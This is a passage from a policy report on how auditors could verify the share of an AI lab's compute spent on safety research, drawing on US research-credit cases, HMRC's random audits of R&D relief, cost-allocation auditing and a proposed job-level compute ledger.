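Advisers to claimants think judges now demand more proof than the rules require. DLA Piper's *What's Enough?* (2023) predicted that *Little Sandy* would encourage the IRS to keep demanding extensive detail. EY (2023) warned that the court's sharper definition of the scientific method may conflict with the regulations, which leave more to the circumstances of each case. Miller Canfield's *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023) said the decision arguably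 undermines Congress's aim of stimulating research.

The critics could point to a steam pipe in *Phoenix*. The pipe had to carry steam at over 400 degrees to a university building through ground at about 50 degrees, and the heat would have burst a badly designed one. The engineers drafted a design, ran it through stress-analysis software, added bends and joints where the stress was too high, and repeated this until the program predicted no ruptures. That looks much like systematic trial and error. But a witness said that only three men had worked on the problem, while the timesheets showed that a draftsman had too. The judge couldn't tell who else had, and rejected the claim for the pipe along with the rest. Few working engineers would keep records that could have saved the claim.

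By contrast, the Seventh Circuit accepted that the regulations require no particular form of record, and *George* suggests that ordinary business records can be enough. Tax Controversy 360 notes that the judge in *George* rejected the IRS's rigid demands for proof of the 80% test even though the company had kept no detailed logs. The law firm Taft's *R&D Tax Credits* places the same decision in a line of cases that discount testimony and require documents. Both readings are consistent with the decision, because the claims that succeeded were backed by data from the trials, while those that failed rested mostly on later testimony. Requiring only the evidence a real experiment would leave seems reasonable, but the steam pipe case shows that judges sometimes require more.

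A claimant also has to explain its work to people who can't judge it without help. The judge in *Phoenix* received many design drawings without explanation and learned nothing from them, as the firm's own lawyer had conceded. The IRS is losing expertise. Roberson and colleagues report that it lost about 27% of its workforce in 2025, and that relatively junior engineers now lead more of its examinations. It has also stopped referring certain software claims to MITRE, an outside research organisation, after the government cancelled the contracts. An auditor of a lab's safety share would also depend on the lab's explanations, and would need enough expertise to notice a bad one.

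### The questions that decide a claim

The same few questions settle most of these disputes, and each has a counterpart for compute.

| Research credit | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Did staff test alternatives, or did an expert simply choose one? | Did the job test something about safety, or did it only run under a safety team's name? |
| Was the answer still unknown when the company spent the money? | Was the job research, or the routine repeat of an established test? |
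| Can the company tie each cost to one project and one year? | Can the lab tie each GPU-hour to one job, one purpose and the period reported? |
| Does any estimate rest on records? | When a job served two purposes, what is the evidence for the split? |
| Do records kept for other reasons agree with the claim? | Do the job's settings and output match its label? |
| Would the company have paid the cost anyway? | Would the lab have run the job without the safety experiment? |
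| Did someone else pay for the work? | Has another organisation counted the same compute? |

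## How much misclassification have audits found, and what reduced it?

Random audits are a better guide than court cases to how often research claims are wrong. In Britain, HMRC examined a random sample of claims in full and concluded that error and fraud accounted for about a sixth of R&D relief in 2020–21, more than four times the rate it had previously reported.

### Five hundred claims

Britain then had two R&D schemes. The more generous one was for small and medium-sized companies and could pay cash to those making a loss. The other, the expenditure credit, was mainly for large companies.

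HMRC (2023) fully audited a random sample of 500 claims that small and medium-sized companies had filed in 2020–21. Companies could not opt out. HMRC excluded large businesses, whose claims its dedicated managers already reviewed, and estimated their errors separately.

According to the National Audit Office's *Report by the Comptroller and Auditor General* (2023), HMRC had finished 484 of the audits when it calculated the result. It estimated the outcomes of the other 16, then added an allowance for errors its caseworkers had missed. The sampling example for a 6% safety share has no such allowance, so it assumes the auditor judges every job correctly.

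| Scheme | Earlier estimate for 2020–21 | After the random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-company scheme | 5.5% (£303 million) | 24.4% (£1.04 billion) |
| Expenditure credit | 0.9% (£33 million) | 3.6% (£90 million) |
| Both | 3.6% (£336 million) | 16.7% (£1.13 billion) |

The range around the 16.7% is 13.0% to 23.2%, so even its lower end is more than three times the old figure. The money lost rose less than the rate did, by a factor of 3.4 against 4.6, because the total cost of the reliefs implied by the two estimates fell from about £9.3 billion to £6.8 billion. A revised total can therefore change an error rate, just as it can change a safety share.

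About half of the claims contained some error. In 25% of claims, HMRC found no qualifying research but no particular sign of fraud, and in another 19% the research was real but the company had claimed too much. A table in the same document extrapolates from the sample to all claims and puts the wholly invalid ones at 14%. Fewer than 10% of claims showed signs of fraud, and these made up less than 5% of the value. HMRC counted a claim as fraud only if a caseworker found evidence of deliberate misrepresentation, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate.

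Small claims had much higher error rates than large ones. Where a company claimed for less than £10,000 of spending, 78% of the value was wrong, compared with 13% where it claimed for more than £1 million. First-time claimants had an error rate of 38%, against 22% for the rest. Using a specialist R&D adviser made almost no difference (25% with one, 24% without), which is a little surprising, since companies hire advisers partly to get the boundary between R&D and other work right.

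### Why the earlier method missed so much

HMRC's earlier estimates started from claims that its officers had already picked out as risky, and assumed a lower error rate for the rest. At one time HMRC checked only about 1% of claims, according to *HMRC performance in 2022–23* (2024), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who oversee public spending. The estimates therefore depended almost entirely on the error rate assumed for unchecked claims.

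Suppose officers check the riskiest 1% of claims and find that half the money in them was wrongly claimed. If they assume 3% for the rest, and the claims are of similar size, they will estimate an overall rate of 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 3%, or about 3.5%. If the true rate among the rest is 16%, the overall rate is 16.3%, but the officers would have found the same errors in the claims they checked. Checking the same kind of claim more thoroughly would not have corrected the estimate.

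The National Audit Office had warned that the true level could be very different, and had qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts over these reliefs every year since 2019–20. The Public Accounts Committee thought HMRC had uncovered the problem only because the committee and the NAO kept prompting it. Although HMRC loses money when claims are wrong, it took outside pressure to make it measure the loss properly.

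### The fall after 2021–22

HMRC repeated the exercise, reporting the second result in *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) and the third in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). For the year between those two results, the National Audit Office reports a revised overall figure, and the consultancy ABGI UK breaks it down by scheme in its summary, *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*.

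| Year | Both schemes | Small-company scheme | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% (£1.13 billion) | 24.4% | First random audit |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) | 25.8% | Second random audit |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% (£759 million) | 14.7% | Revised estimate |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% (£493 million) | 11.1% | Third random audit |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% (£442 million) | 11.0% | Illustrative |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% (£475 million) | 11.0% | Illustrative |

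The last two rows are projections that assume hardly any further improvement among smaller companies and a rate of 1.3% for large ones. The rate for large companies is low partly because of a new method, in which experienced caseworkers did desk reviews of random samples of these companies' claims. Desk reviews are better than the assumptions HMRC used before, but they probably find less than full audits would.

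The range for 2023–24 is 3.8% to 11.1%, which includes the previous year's 9.9%. HMRC says the small-company rate for 2023–24 is not statistically different from the rate for 2022–23. There is good evidence that error has fallen a lot since 2021–22, but only weak evidence that it was still falling after 2022–23.

The estimates also differ in which spending they cover. ABGI UK notes that the 2022–23 estimate was the first to cover only spending in that accounting period. The first audit covered claims filed in 2020–21, mostly for spending one or two years earlier. This change may explain some of the drop from 17.6% to 9.9%, but it seems unlikely to explain much of it.

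### What deserves the credit

HMRC and Parliament made several changes in a short time. HMRC increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500 in 2024. From April 2023 the small-company scheme became less generous and the expenditure credit became more generous. From August 2023 companies had to claim digitally, submit the additional information form and name any adviser. HMRC also stopped paying most credits into advisers' bank accounts, and a single merged scheme replaced most of the old system for accounting periods starting from April 2024.

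Together, these reforms probably caused the improvement, because the second random audit covered claims from before most of them and found no improvement. Each reform's contribution is much harder to estimate, because the reforms overlapped and HMRC tested none of them separately.

HMRC particularly credits digital claims and the information form. That is plausible, since around half of claimants had previously sent nothing to support their claim. The number of small-company claims fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. HMRC found the largest reduction in value among claims for less than £20,000 of spending, and sharp falls in sectors such as hospitality, where the second audit had found 91% of the value to be wrong. So the companies that stopped claiming often had little research to describe.

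But in the second audit, those claims for under £20,000 of spending accounted for only about £24 million of the £1.33 billion of error among smaller companies. Removing all of them would have cut the total by less than 2%. Claims for between £100,000 and £1 million accounted for about £850 million. Most of the improvement must have come from larger claimants who withdrew, claimed less or took more care, and the published figures don't show which.

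More checking probably helped too, though less than the rise in coverage suggests. HMRC checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% the year before, mainly because the number of claims fell by a third. The number of checks rose only from 8,300 to 9,700. Before the results came in, HMRC judged that its operational measures would cut error in the small-company scheme by £250 million in 2022–23. The total fall that year was £578 million.

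Part of the later fall in the error rate came from a shift of relief between schemes. Parliament had raised the expenditure credit from 13% to 20% and cut the small-company rates, so after April 2023 a larger share of relief went through the credit, which has a much lower error rate. If each scheme had kept its 2022–23 error rate, this shift alone would have reduced the overall rate from 9.9% to about 7.9%, roughly half of that year's fall. Similarly, if an AI lab's customer-service compute grew quickly and was easy to label, the error rate for its whole ledger would fall even if the lab labelled safety work no better than before.

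The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on the 2025–26 accounts because of error and fraud in these reliefs, so five years of effort have not brought the rate down to a level the government's auditor accepts.

### Genuine claimants

Advisers complained that HMRC's campaign also hurt companies doing real research. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) described officers rejecting valid claims because they could not tell them from bad ones, and companies giving up because a challenge would cost too much. TaxWatch campaigns against tax abuse and so has no interest in defending weak claims, but its *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) mentions a business that moved its research abroad after a frustrating enquiry. HMRC told MPs that it had to act and did not accept that it had discouraged research.

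HMRC's own data give the critics some support. Complaints doubled from 212 in 2022–23 to 423 in 2023–24, though this was still under 5% of the number of checks. HMRC writes that the proportion of complaints it upheld, accepting fault in its own conduct, rose to around half, but its table shows a fall from 55% to 44%. It rarely changed its decisions on the claims themselves. Of the 251 formal reviews it concluded in 2023–24, it upheld the original decision in 214 and cancelled it in fewer than five. *HMRC's view on R&D compliance activity* (2025), by the accountancy firm HaysMac, reported that by late 2025 there were fewer new enquiries but genuine claimants were still caught up in old ones.

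ICAEW (2023) points out that HMRC's error rate includes valid claims that companies drop because defending them costs more than they are worth. BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?* makes the same criticism and adds that many eligible companies no longer claim. Both organizations represent or advise claimants, but the argument is sound and applies most strongly to small claims.

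Abandoned valid claims can't explain the headline figure, however. In the first audit, claims for under £50,000 of spending accounted for about £90 million of the £1.12 billion of error among smaller companies. If all of that came from companies abandoning valid claims, the true rate would fall only from 24% to about 22%. The rate would match the old estimate only if companies had abandoned a great many valid claims worth hundreds of thousands of pounds each.

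The audits also missed some errors. The National Audit Office reviewed 60 of the cases and found that caseworkers had sometimes let small errors go, and had left out two corrections because the company had old losses to offset them. More than half of the 60 cases concerned information technology, yet officers decided whether to consult HMRC's technical experts. In one case, an officer wanted to consult them, but they had no capacity.

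A false positive in a lab's audit would also harm the lab. If an auditor rejected every safety job whose purpose was hard to explain, researchers might avoid unusual experiments or stop labelling them as safety. The lab's published safety share would then fall for reasons unrelated to its research.

### Relabelling for money

Economists have tried to measure how much ordinary spending companies relabel as research when a tax break depends on it. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu did so in a 2021 study of Chinese firms near an R&D threshold. Economists doing this kind of research look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms reporting just enough R&D to qualify. Bunching shows that firms responded to the incentive, but not whether they did more research or relabeled other spending.

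*Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024), a paper on statistical methods, sets out how to separate the two. It defines the degree of relabelling as

δ = (reported amount − real amount) ÷ reported amount

A company that reports $10 million of research but did $8 million has a δ of 20%. Under the weak assumptions of the 2021 study, the best δ for a company depends on the ratio *t*/*c*, where *t* is the tax rate that determines the saving and *c* is how costly it is to relabel. Economists can't observe the real amount of research, but with two separate measurements of bunching they can solve for the cost of relabelling and the strength of the real response. Alternatively, they could use a third party's record of what each firm actually did.

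HMRC's random audits produced something close to such a record. Its error rate by value has the same form as δ, although it includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate relabelling. The model also helps explain why nobody can say how much each change contributed to the British improvement. A loss-making company that wrongly labelled £100 of spending as research could get about £33 in cash before April 2023 and about £19 under the new rates. That cut in *t* came within months of the information form and more checks, which raised *c*. Each change should reduce relabelling, and the two together can't be distinguished in the data from a larger change in either. But the rate cut can't explain the improvement for 2022–23, because it applied only to later spending.

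The form of enforcement affects how people misreport. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models an authority that uses reported data to sort taxpayers into classes, then audits profits on one side of a cutoff for each class. It predicts that reported profits will cluster just on the unaudited side of each cutoff. If the authority correctly verifies the sorting data, taxpayers have no incentive to manipulate them. This result is theoretical and depends on verification working as intended, but it suggests checking the labels in a lab's compute ledger directly. If a certifier instead investigated only labs whose safety share looked suspicious, labs would soon learn which shares avoid investigation.

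### What this means for a share that a lab volunteers

Small British companies overclaimed by a quarter, but that does not justify cutting Anthropic's 6% by the same proportion. Those companies stood to gain cash, often had little experience of the rules, and in many cases relied on advisers who were paid a share of the relief. A leading AI lab is large, employs people who understand the work, and gets no money for reporting a higher figure.

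The size of the correction depends heavily on which error rate is used for comparison. If the lab's error rate were the 1.3% that HMRC assumes for large companies, the 6% would become 5.9%. At the 13% found in claims for more than £1 million of spending, it would be 5.2%, and at the small-company rate of 24.4%, it would be 4.5%. None of these rates is an estimate of Anthropic's error, which could also be in the other direction. A different definition or total could change the figure by more than any of these corrections.

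Without money at stake, one cause of error disappears but others remain. HMRC found signs of fraud in only a small minority of claims, and much of the remaining error came from companies that misunderstood or misapplied the definition of research. Those companies had a statutory definition, guidance and decades of practice to consult. AI labs have no agreed definition of safety work, so their staff have more room to misjudge what counts. Until there is one, an auditor can measure only whether a lab followed its own definition.

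A low error rate among published safety shares would also be weak evidence about labs in general. HMRC could sample from all claims because a company must file one to get the relief. Labs don't have to publish a safety share, and a lab with an embarrassingly low one can withhold it.

British experience also suggests measuring misclassification early. HMRC ran its first random audit after the cost of the reliefs had grown to billions of pounds a year, so it has no comparable figure from before the abuse took hold. Labs still publish their safety shares of compute voluntarily, if at all, so a random audit of jobs now would give a baseline. If a minimum share later became binding, an auditor could compare against that baseline to tell whether labs had begun to relabel capability research to meet it.

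## How do auditors test the way a company divides its costs?

HMRC's officers examined only the costs that companies had claimed as research. The auditors of a company's annual accounts look at all its costs and judge whether the company put each in the right category, including shared costs that must be split between several categories. Their work is therefore closer than a tax examiner's to checking a lab's whole compute bill. But they test only the divisions that accounting rules require, and those rules don't require a company to separate out safety research.

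### What counts as R&D in the accounts

The American standard for research and development costs is ASC 730, from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. It defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that the company hopes will lead to a new or much better product, service or process. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design, and includes building and testing prototypes. Routine changes to existing products, market research, and quality control during commercial production don't count.

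By this definition, training a new model is R&D, and an experiment to find out when a model deceives its users normally is too. Running safety classifiers on customers' requests probably isn't R&D, because it is part of supplying the service. Anthropic's decision to leave its classifiers out of the 6% therefore roughly matches the accounting boundary.

ASC 730 covers more compute than the research credit does. A lab that buys chips for general use records them as an asset and expenses part of their cost each year as depreciation. Depreciation on chips used for research is an R&D expense, whereas the credit allows only rented machines. R&D expense also includes "a reasonable allocation of indirect costs", such as electricity. R&D expense is therefore a better starting point than qualified research expenses for the total used to calculate a safety share, though a certifier would have to take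 out salaries and other costs that aren't compute.

The international standard, IAS 38, sets the tests that decide when development costs become an asset. A company must record them as one once it can show that:

- it can complete the project technically
- it intends to finish and use or sell the result
- it is able to use or sell the result
- the result will probably earn money or save costs
- it has the resources to finish
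- it can measure the cost reliably

If the company can't tell where research ended and development began, it must treat the whole cost as research and charge it against profit at once.

This could distort a comparison between labs. Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion on research compute, $60 million of it on safety. One, in the US, charges the full amount against profit, so safety makes up 6% of its expense. The other, following IAS 38, records $400 million of model development as an asset and charges the remaining $600 million, so safety makes up 10% of its expense. A certifier should use what a lab spent during the period, not what it charged against profit.

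### Testing a shared bill

To check a cost that belongs entirely to research, an auditor picks entries from the accounts and traces each to an invoice, contract or payroll record. This works well for a bill from an outside laboratory, but less well for a cloud bill that covers both research and customer service, because the invoice is genuine however the company divides the cost.

A company divides shared costs with an allocation key, a rule such as splitting rent by floor area. To test the key, an auditor typically does the following:

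1. Agree the shared total with the invoices and the ledger.
2. Check the data behind the key, such as floor plans or usage logs.
3. Consider whether the key follows whatever causes the cost.
4. Recalculate the split.
5. Try another reasonable key and see how much the answer changes.

Trying another allocation key is especially useful for compute because GPU-hours vary in price. Suppose a lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours, half at $2 under a long contract and half at $4 at short notice, for a total of $3 million. Its safety researchers use 60,000 of the 1,000,000 hours.

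| Price applied to the safety hours | Safety cost | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, $3 | $180,000 | 6% |
| Actual price, if all ran on the $2 chips | $120,000 | 4% |
| Actual price, if all ran on the $4 chips | $240,000 | 8% |

The price of compute can vary widely. According to the investor-research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Because of such price differences, a safety share measured in dollars would depend partly on which chips the lab's scheduler assigned to the safety team.

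Measuring in GPU-hours avoids the price problem but doesn't settle how to count idle chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, 70% of which it can't cancel. It has to pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. If a fifth of a lab's capacity sat idle, a safety share of 6% of the hours used would be 4.8% of the hours paid for. A lab could defend either figure, but it shouldn't be free to switch between them.

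Tully also reports that Anthropic has begun buying some chips instead of only renting, so its yearly costs now depend partly on how long it expects to use them. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if the company expects to use it for three years, and $5,000 if it expects six. Auditors compare such estimates with how long the company has kept similar equipment.

Auditors also compare each year's figures with the previous year's. A company may change its key for good reasons, but the change can look like a change in the business. Suppose a lab's safety share rises from 6% to 8% in a year when it also adopts a new key. If the old key would have given 6.5%, only half a point of the rise came from how the lab used its chips. The lab should publish that year's figures under both keys.

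American auditing standards also require auditors to look for incentives and pressures to misstate the accounts, such as a bonus that depends on one number. Motive affects which errors matter. In guidance from 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, warned companies and auditors against relying on a percentage threshold alone to judge whether an error is material. A small error can be material if it raises managers' pay or concerns a part of the business that investors watch closely. By that reasoning, a small error in a lab's safety share could be material, but only if the lab's accounts included that share.

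### Tankers and the Navy

Newport News Shipbuilding, a Virginia yard that builds aircraft carriers and submarines for the US Navy, faced a dispute over the label "independent R&D", which means research a defence contractor chooses to do for itself. The US government lets a contractor recover part of the cost of this research by adding it to overheads and spreading it across its contracts. Research that a particular contract requires isn't independent, and the customer for that contract should bear the cost.

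In the 1990s the yard also designed double-hulled oil tankers for commercial customers. The government alleged that the yard had charged this design work as independent R&D, and that the Navy had therefore paid for much of it. In 2003 Northrop Grumman, the defence company that had bought the yard two years earlier, agreed to pay $60 million to settle the case.

Suppose a shipyard spends $10 million on tanker design and the Navy accounts for 90% of its work. If the yard charges the cost to its tanker contracts, the Navy pays nothing. If it calls the work independent R&D and spreads the cost across all its contracts in proportion to the work on each, the Navy pays $9 million.

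Payroll records and a defence auditor's floor check might not expose the alleged error, which lay in how the yard classified the whole project. An engineer whose timesheet named the tanker project would have been working on it, and the work was design. An auditor of a safety share could miss the same kind of error by confirming that every job belonged to the project named in the ledger without checking whether that project was safety work.

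The rule was also unclear. A federal judge in the Newport News case thought a contract could require research without mentioning it, if the company needed the research to do the job. In *ATK Thiokol* (2010), which involved a rocket motor maker, a federal appeals court read the same rule more narrowly and asked whether the contract specifically required the work. Newport News would have had a better defence under that reading. The yard's accountants had good reason to find the boundary difficult, but the uncertainty also let them choose the answer that suited the company.

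### The figures a chief executive sees

Accounts normally add a company's businesses together, which can hide a failing division behind a successful one. ASC 280, the American standard on segment reporting, requires companies to report their main divisions separately and relies on their own management to identify them. An operating segment is a part of the company that can earn revenue and incur expenses, has its own financial information, and has results that the "chief operating decision maker" regularly reviews to judge its performance and allocate resources. The decision maker is usually the chief executive or a small group of top managers. A segment generally needs its own disclosure once it reaches 10% of combined revenue, profit or assets.

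A 2023 amendment also requires a company to disclose, for each segment, the significant expenses that it regularly provides to the decision maker and includes in the segment's profit. This applies to companies with only one segment too. The standard sets no percentage threshold for a significant expense.

A safety team earns no revenue, so it wouldn't normally be a segment. Its compute could appear only as a significant expense inside one, and only if the chief executive regularly received the figure or could easily compute it from regular reports. A quarterly report giving the safety share as a percentage, along with the compute cost it applies to, would be enough. Whether 6% is significant would then be a matter of judgement. A single estimate for one week in July is far from regular reporting.

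The rule gives companies an incentive to withhold figures from the chief executive, because doing so can keep them out of the accounts. A regulator could counter this by requiring labs to give their chief executives a quarterly figure for the safety share. The accountants would then have to decide whether to disclose it, and the auditors would have to consider that decision. Labs could still define the share differently, because ASC 280 lets companies report the measures that management uses.

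For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, another American rule will make companies break down their expense lines by type, such as staff pay and depreciation. This may make it easier to separate R&D salaries from the cost of owned chips, but it won't show what the chips were used for.

### Profit moved inside a company

In January 2026 the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM) agreed to pay a $40 million penalty to settle SEC charges over its Nutrition segment, without admitting or denying the findings. ADM had told investors to expect Nutrition's operating profit to grow by 15% to 20% a year. It had also said that it recorded sales between Nutrition and its other segments at roughly market prices.

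According to the SEC, when the Nutrition segment was heading for a shortfall in 2021 and 2022, executives moved profit into it from other segments through adjustments that included retroactive rebates and price changes on terms that outside customers didn't get. The company and two former executives settled, and the SEC separately sued a third.

Sales between segments cancel out when a company adds its segments together. If one division gives another a $20 million rebate, the first division's profit falls by $20 million, the second's rises by the same amount, and the company's total doesn't change. ADM's shares still fell by about 24% in a day in January 2024, after it announced an investigation into accounting at its Nutrition segment, put its chief financial officer on leave and cut its profit forecast.

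Relabelling capability jobs as safety would also leave the lab's total compute unchanged, so reconciling the ledger to that total wouldn't reveal it. Auditors of internal sales compare the prices with what outsiders pay and look for adjustments made late in the year, especially ones that bring a result just up to its target. Safety labels have no market price to compare, but an auditor could look for labels that changed shortly before the lab published its safety share and find out who asked for the changes. Motive was easy to find at ADM, where part of executives' share awards depended on the Nutrition segment's profit growth. If a lab paid its managers for reaching a minimum safety share, the auditor should expect similar pressure.

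### One line for all of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 as its application to sell shares to the public, reports its headline cost as a single expense called compute and infrastructure. This groups costs by type rather than purpose, so it combines compute that other companies might divide between cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers) and R&D.

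The grouping fits how Anthropic describes its operations. The "single, fungible pool" in the filing is compute that the company directs among research, model development, serving customers and internal use, with no separate category for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The way management assesses costs is close to the test in ASC 280, so if management really does assess compute only in total, the standard doesn't require the company to publish the cost of safety research.

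The pool may also be less interchangeable than the phrase suggests. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. If a cluster was built for one kind of work, an auditor could treat that as some evidence of what ran on it, though not of whether the work was for safety.

Gan calculated from the filing's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73% respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and customers who don't pay.

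The table applies these percentages to the reported totals. The 2025 figures come from *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
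| For paying customers, at most | $2.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| For everything else, at least | $4.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Paying customers' compute per dollar of revenue, at most | 61 cents | 15 cents |

An auditor checking consistency would start with the last row, which shows that the ceiling on the cost of serving customers fell by three quarters relative to revenue. The cause could be higher prices, more efficient use of chips, or a change in which compute the company counts as serving customers. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

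Press reports closely match the table's 61 and 15 cents, but this is weak confirmation because the reported figures may ultimately come from Anthropic too. Epoch AI estimated that compute for serving customers cost about $2.7 billion in 2025, based on a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40%. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* cites a Reuters report from September 2026 that put the margin above 80% before model training and payments to distributors.

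Epoch AI also treated the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as the company's R&D compute. Adding the $2.7 billion gives $6.8 billion, about half a billion less than the total in the filing. Free users, internal use or mistakes in the press reports could explain the gap. So even the boundary around research compute, which is the easier one to draw, is uncertain by several percent of the total.

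### Which way the incentive points

Investors care about gross margin, which gives an AI company a motive to label doubtful compute as research. Before any other direct costs, Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 would have been about 45% if it had counted all its compute as a cost of serving customers, and about 85% if it had counted only $2.4 billion of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, a 1% difference in the price is worth about $610 million. An auditor has to consider this kind of motive, though it is not evidence that Anthropic misclassified anything.

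This motive would make a safety share look smaller. Suppose research accounts for 73% of a lab's compute, and safety for 6% of that research compute. If the lab moves another 5% of its total compute from customer service to research, the safety share falls to about 5.6%. A lab trying to meet a minimum safety share would want to move compute in the opposite direction, so the two motives partly offset each other. Concern about margins doesn't similarly discourage a lab from counting capability research as safety, because both count as research and investors see the same margin either way.

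Other AI companies have separated research compute from customer compute in their listing documents. Epoch AI used the documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
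| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate from press reports) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

So this division is feasible, at least at the scale of these two companies, but it doesn't separate safety from other research.

### What an audit opinion would cover

An auditor's opinion on a company's annual accounts covers the main statements (balance sheet, income, cash flow and shareholders' equity) and their notes. It gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that they contain no material misstatement. In a share offering, this normally applies to complete financial years. Half-year accounts usually get only a review, which consists mostly of questioning management and comparing figures. Gan's 38% therefore comes from a year that an auditor would have audited, while the 27% comes from a period that normally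 gets only a review.

The audit opinion doesn't cover every number in the prospectus. Anthropic also reports "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. An audit would support the annual revenue and compute cost behind such a ratio, but not the company's choice to present it as a measure of efficiency. The SEC doesn't certify the figures either. The cover page has the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

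American rules also require many listed companies to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. A newly listed company doesn't need this opinion until its second annual report, so a lab that lists in late 2026 would first need one in early 2028. The controls might cover how the lab separates research costs from the cost of serving customers, but they would cover its safety labels only if the labels affected the accounts.

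Auditors don't currently test the way a company divides its costs. Suppose that all the compute Anthropic used in the first half of 2026 for purposes other than serving paying customers was research, and that 6% of it went to safety throughout. The safety compute would have cost about $390 million. If half of that was really capability research, about $195 million would be in the wrong category, which is more than a quarter of the $693 million operating loss that Parekh (2026) gives for the period in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing. Moving that amount to the right category would not change the compute expense, the R&D total or the operating loss, so an auditor who noticed the error would have nothing in the accounts to correct.

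The audited accounts would still help a certifier check the denominator, the lab's total compute. If a lab's ledger showed $7 billion of compute in a year when its audited compute expense was $9 billion, the certifier could ask the lab to explain the $2 billion difference before testing any labels. The safety share itself would need a separate engagement, in which an auditor gives assurance on a non-financial figure.

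## Could a lab's compute records support the same tests?

An auditor certifying a lab's safety share would work mostly from the lab's log of the jobs it ran on its chips. The log can measure compute more reliably than a timesheet measures an engineer's hours, but it contains much less evidence of why anyone ran a job. The safety share depends on the purpose of the jobs as much as on the compute they used.

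### A ledger of every job

In a proposal that the AI Futures Project released in November 2026, Dean and Larsen specify what the log should contain. A lab would enter all the compute it uses in one database, the compute ledger. Each entry would give the type of chip, the period in which the job ran and the GPU-hours it used. The other details would depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it ran | Links |
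|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model and amount of text | Whether the results go into training |
| Internal use of a model | An internal access key | Model and amount of text | Whether the results go into training, and any research jobs launched |
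| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model and amount of text | The job it monitored |

For the last three kinds, the lab would also keep a transcript unless a zero-data-retention agreement applies. An auditor could see how much text passed through an account covered by such an agreement, but not what the text was about. A lab that ran capability research through one of these accounts would leave the auditor very little to examine.

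The proposal includes a mock-up of the ledger with invented entries. In one, the user "mchen" uses 96,000 GPU-hours to run train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9, which is almost certainly a training run for a new model. In another, "rlopez" runs evals.py on rl-envs-v2, which sounds like a test on a set of practice tasks for training models. That entry would look the same whether the researcher wanted to know if a model cheats on the tasks, which would be safety research, or if a new training method raises its scores, which would be capability research.

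### What a tax examiner would find in it

Most of what an examiner wants to know about a research project has a counterpart in the ledger.

| Examiner's question | Ledger field | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the work cost? | Chip type and GPU-hours | Better than in most tax claims, because the machines measure it |
| Who did it? | Owner, or the agent that started the job | Good, unless many people share an account |
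| Which year does it belong to? | Period | Good |
| What did the staff do? | Code and datasets | Good, if the lab keeps the exact versions |
| Which project did it support? | Links between jobs | Good for a chain of jobs, but no field names the project |
| What did the company want to find out? | None | Missing |

The ledger would have easily settled some of the court cases. The chicken producer's witnesses couldn't say what year a vaccine trial took place, whereas a logged job has a date. Links between jobs would help with the deliberately deceptive model in the earlier example, since an auditor could trace the 50,000 GPU-hours of training to the tests that used the trained model.

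The last row shows the serious gap. Dean and Larsen would have the lab log jobs as they run and classify them later, using a mix of AI systems and people. Courts and examiners trust classification after the fact less than any other part of a research claim. Classifying later does let the lab apply one repeatable procedure to every job, whereas thousands of researchers labelling their own work would each use slightly different standards.

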